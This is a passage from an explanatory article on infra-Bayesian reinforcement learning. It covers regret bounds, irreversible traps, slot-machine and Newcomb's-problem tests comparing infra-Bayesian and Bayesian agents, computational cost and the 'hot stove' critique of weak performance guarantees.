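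Appel and Kosoy cover a much wider range of problems. Their learning method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the odds contradict it. Since no bettor can win more than the total wealth, the odds can't contradict a true hypothesis very often. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error over all rounds is at most about 12 with 99% probability, however long the agent plays. Another bettor always bets on low rewards, which keeps the market from being too optimistic for long.

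They apply this to problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. After T episodes, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so for a million episodes the part that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The number of states is still a serious obstacle. Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, so the bound would not be useful until White had played more than 10^134 games.

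All these results hold only if mistakes are reversible. Suppose that under one hypothesis, going left on the first move leads to permanent happiness and going right leads to permanent misery, while under another hypothesis the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret under both, and neither infra-Bayesianism nor ordinary learning theory solves this problem. Repeated games of chess avoid it because losing one game doesn't affect the starting position of the next.

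### Tests on slot machines

In a workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It handles only problems with a single state, such as choosing between slot machines. When they gave it a single probability distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

In the main test, one machine gives a point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent has to find out which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky ones the better machine occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the same probabilities for the machines but doesn't assign probabilities to the two kinds of world.

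| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always chose the machine with the best expected result. Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior. Its median regret was still 595.2.

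The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped machine has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each such pull loses an average of 10 points to catastrophe but otherwise earns 0.4 more than the other machine, for a net loss of 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore typically pulled the trapped machine once in the risky worlds, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it about 64 times.

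That Bayesian agent did have the true hypothesis on its list, with a weight of 1%, and its first catastrophe would have revealed that this hypothesis was true. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the 65% in the table. The test is therefore good evidence that the infra-Bayesian agent can withstand a very bad prior, but it provides little evidence of what happens when the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

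When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to pull the poorer machine almost always. On average, it lost more points this way than caution could have saved. Only 1% of the worlds were risky, and the Bayesian agent could lose at most 960 points in each, so the risky worlds added at most 9.6 points to the Bayesian agent's average regret.

In another test, the chance of a reward could change unpredictably on every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, where the chance was never below 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but Aryal and colleagues had made each of them certain that each machine's chance was fixed at one end of its range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed values equally likely would also have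 chosen the second machine.

A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test examined its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

### Caution, cost and the hot stove

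If the agent is too cautious, that is partly because of the hypotheses it was given. In the test with changing odds, it would have kept choosing the second machine even if the first had paid better a thousand times in a row, because its only hypothesis allowed the odds to worsen at any moment. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary could make the first machine look attractive as a lure. An agent that also gave some weight to the hypothesis that the odds are stable could learn to switch, but someone has to supply that hypothesis, as with a Bayesian's prior.

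Computation is a harder problem. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm isn't efficient and leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve square-root regret in the same setting. There is a fast algorithm for learning two-player games in which the agent can see its opponent's actions, as in chess, but its regret bound also grows with the number of states. Aryal and colleagues reduce computation by storing only the corners of each set, because the worst case always lies at a corner and updating never creates new corners. They have shown this only for small problems, and their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

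The deepest objection is to the guarantees themselves. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls those for general environments "pretty weak" and illustrates this with a hot stove. In the example, an agent has learned that it loses 1 point by touching the stove, but it knows nothing about the rest of its day, in which it could lose up to 3 points. By staying away from the stove, it can guarantee a loss of no more than 3 points a day. If the rest of the day takes away nothing half the time and 3 points the other half, an agent that touches the stove every day loses an average of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points. That is within the guarantee, so a policy with low regret may touch the stove whenever life is much better than the worst case.

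A partial explanation of the good days can be enough to rule this out. Suppose the bad days are those whose number isn't divisible by any square greater than 1, which is about 61% of them. An agent may be unable to represent this rule but still consider the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth day is good. Under that hypothesis, up to two-thirds of the days could be bad, so the agent can guarantee a loss of no more than 2 points a day. It would lose about 2.8 points a day by touching the stove every day, so a policy with low regret can't do that. Ordinary learning theory doesn't provide this guarantee when none of the agent's hypotheses matches the exact rule.

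One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses such as "everything except the stove loses the agent at most 1.5 points a day on average". The period for that average is hard to choose. A limit on the average over any 100 days fails once a bad stretch lasts long enough, and stretches that keep doubling in length, like the runs of coin flips, would eventually break a limit over any fixed number of days. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life can't fail this way, but the agent would have to spend a large part of its life finding out whether the limit held.
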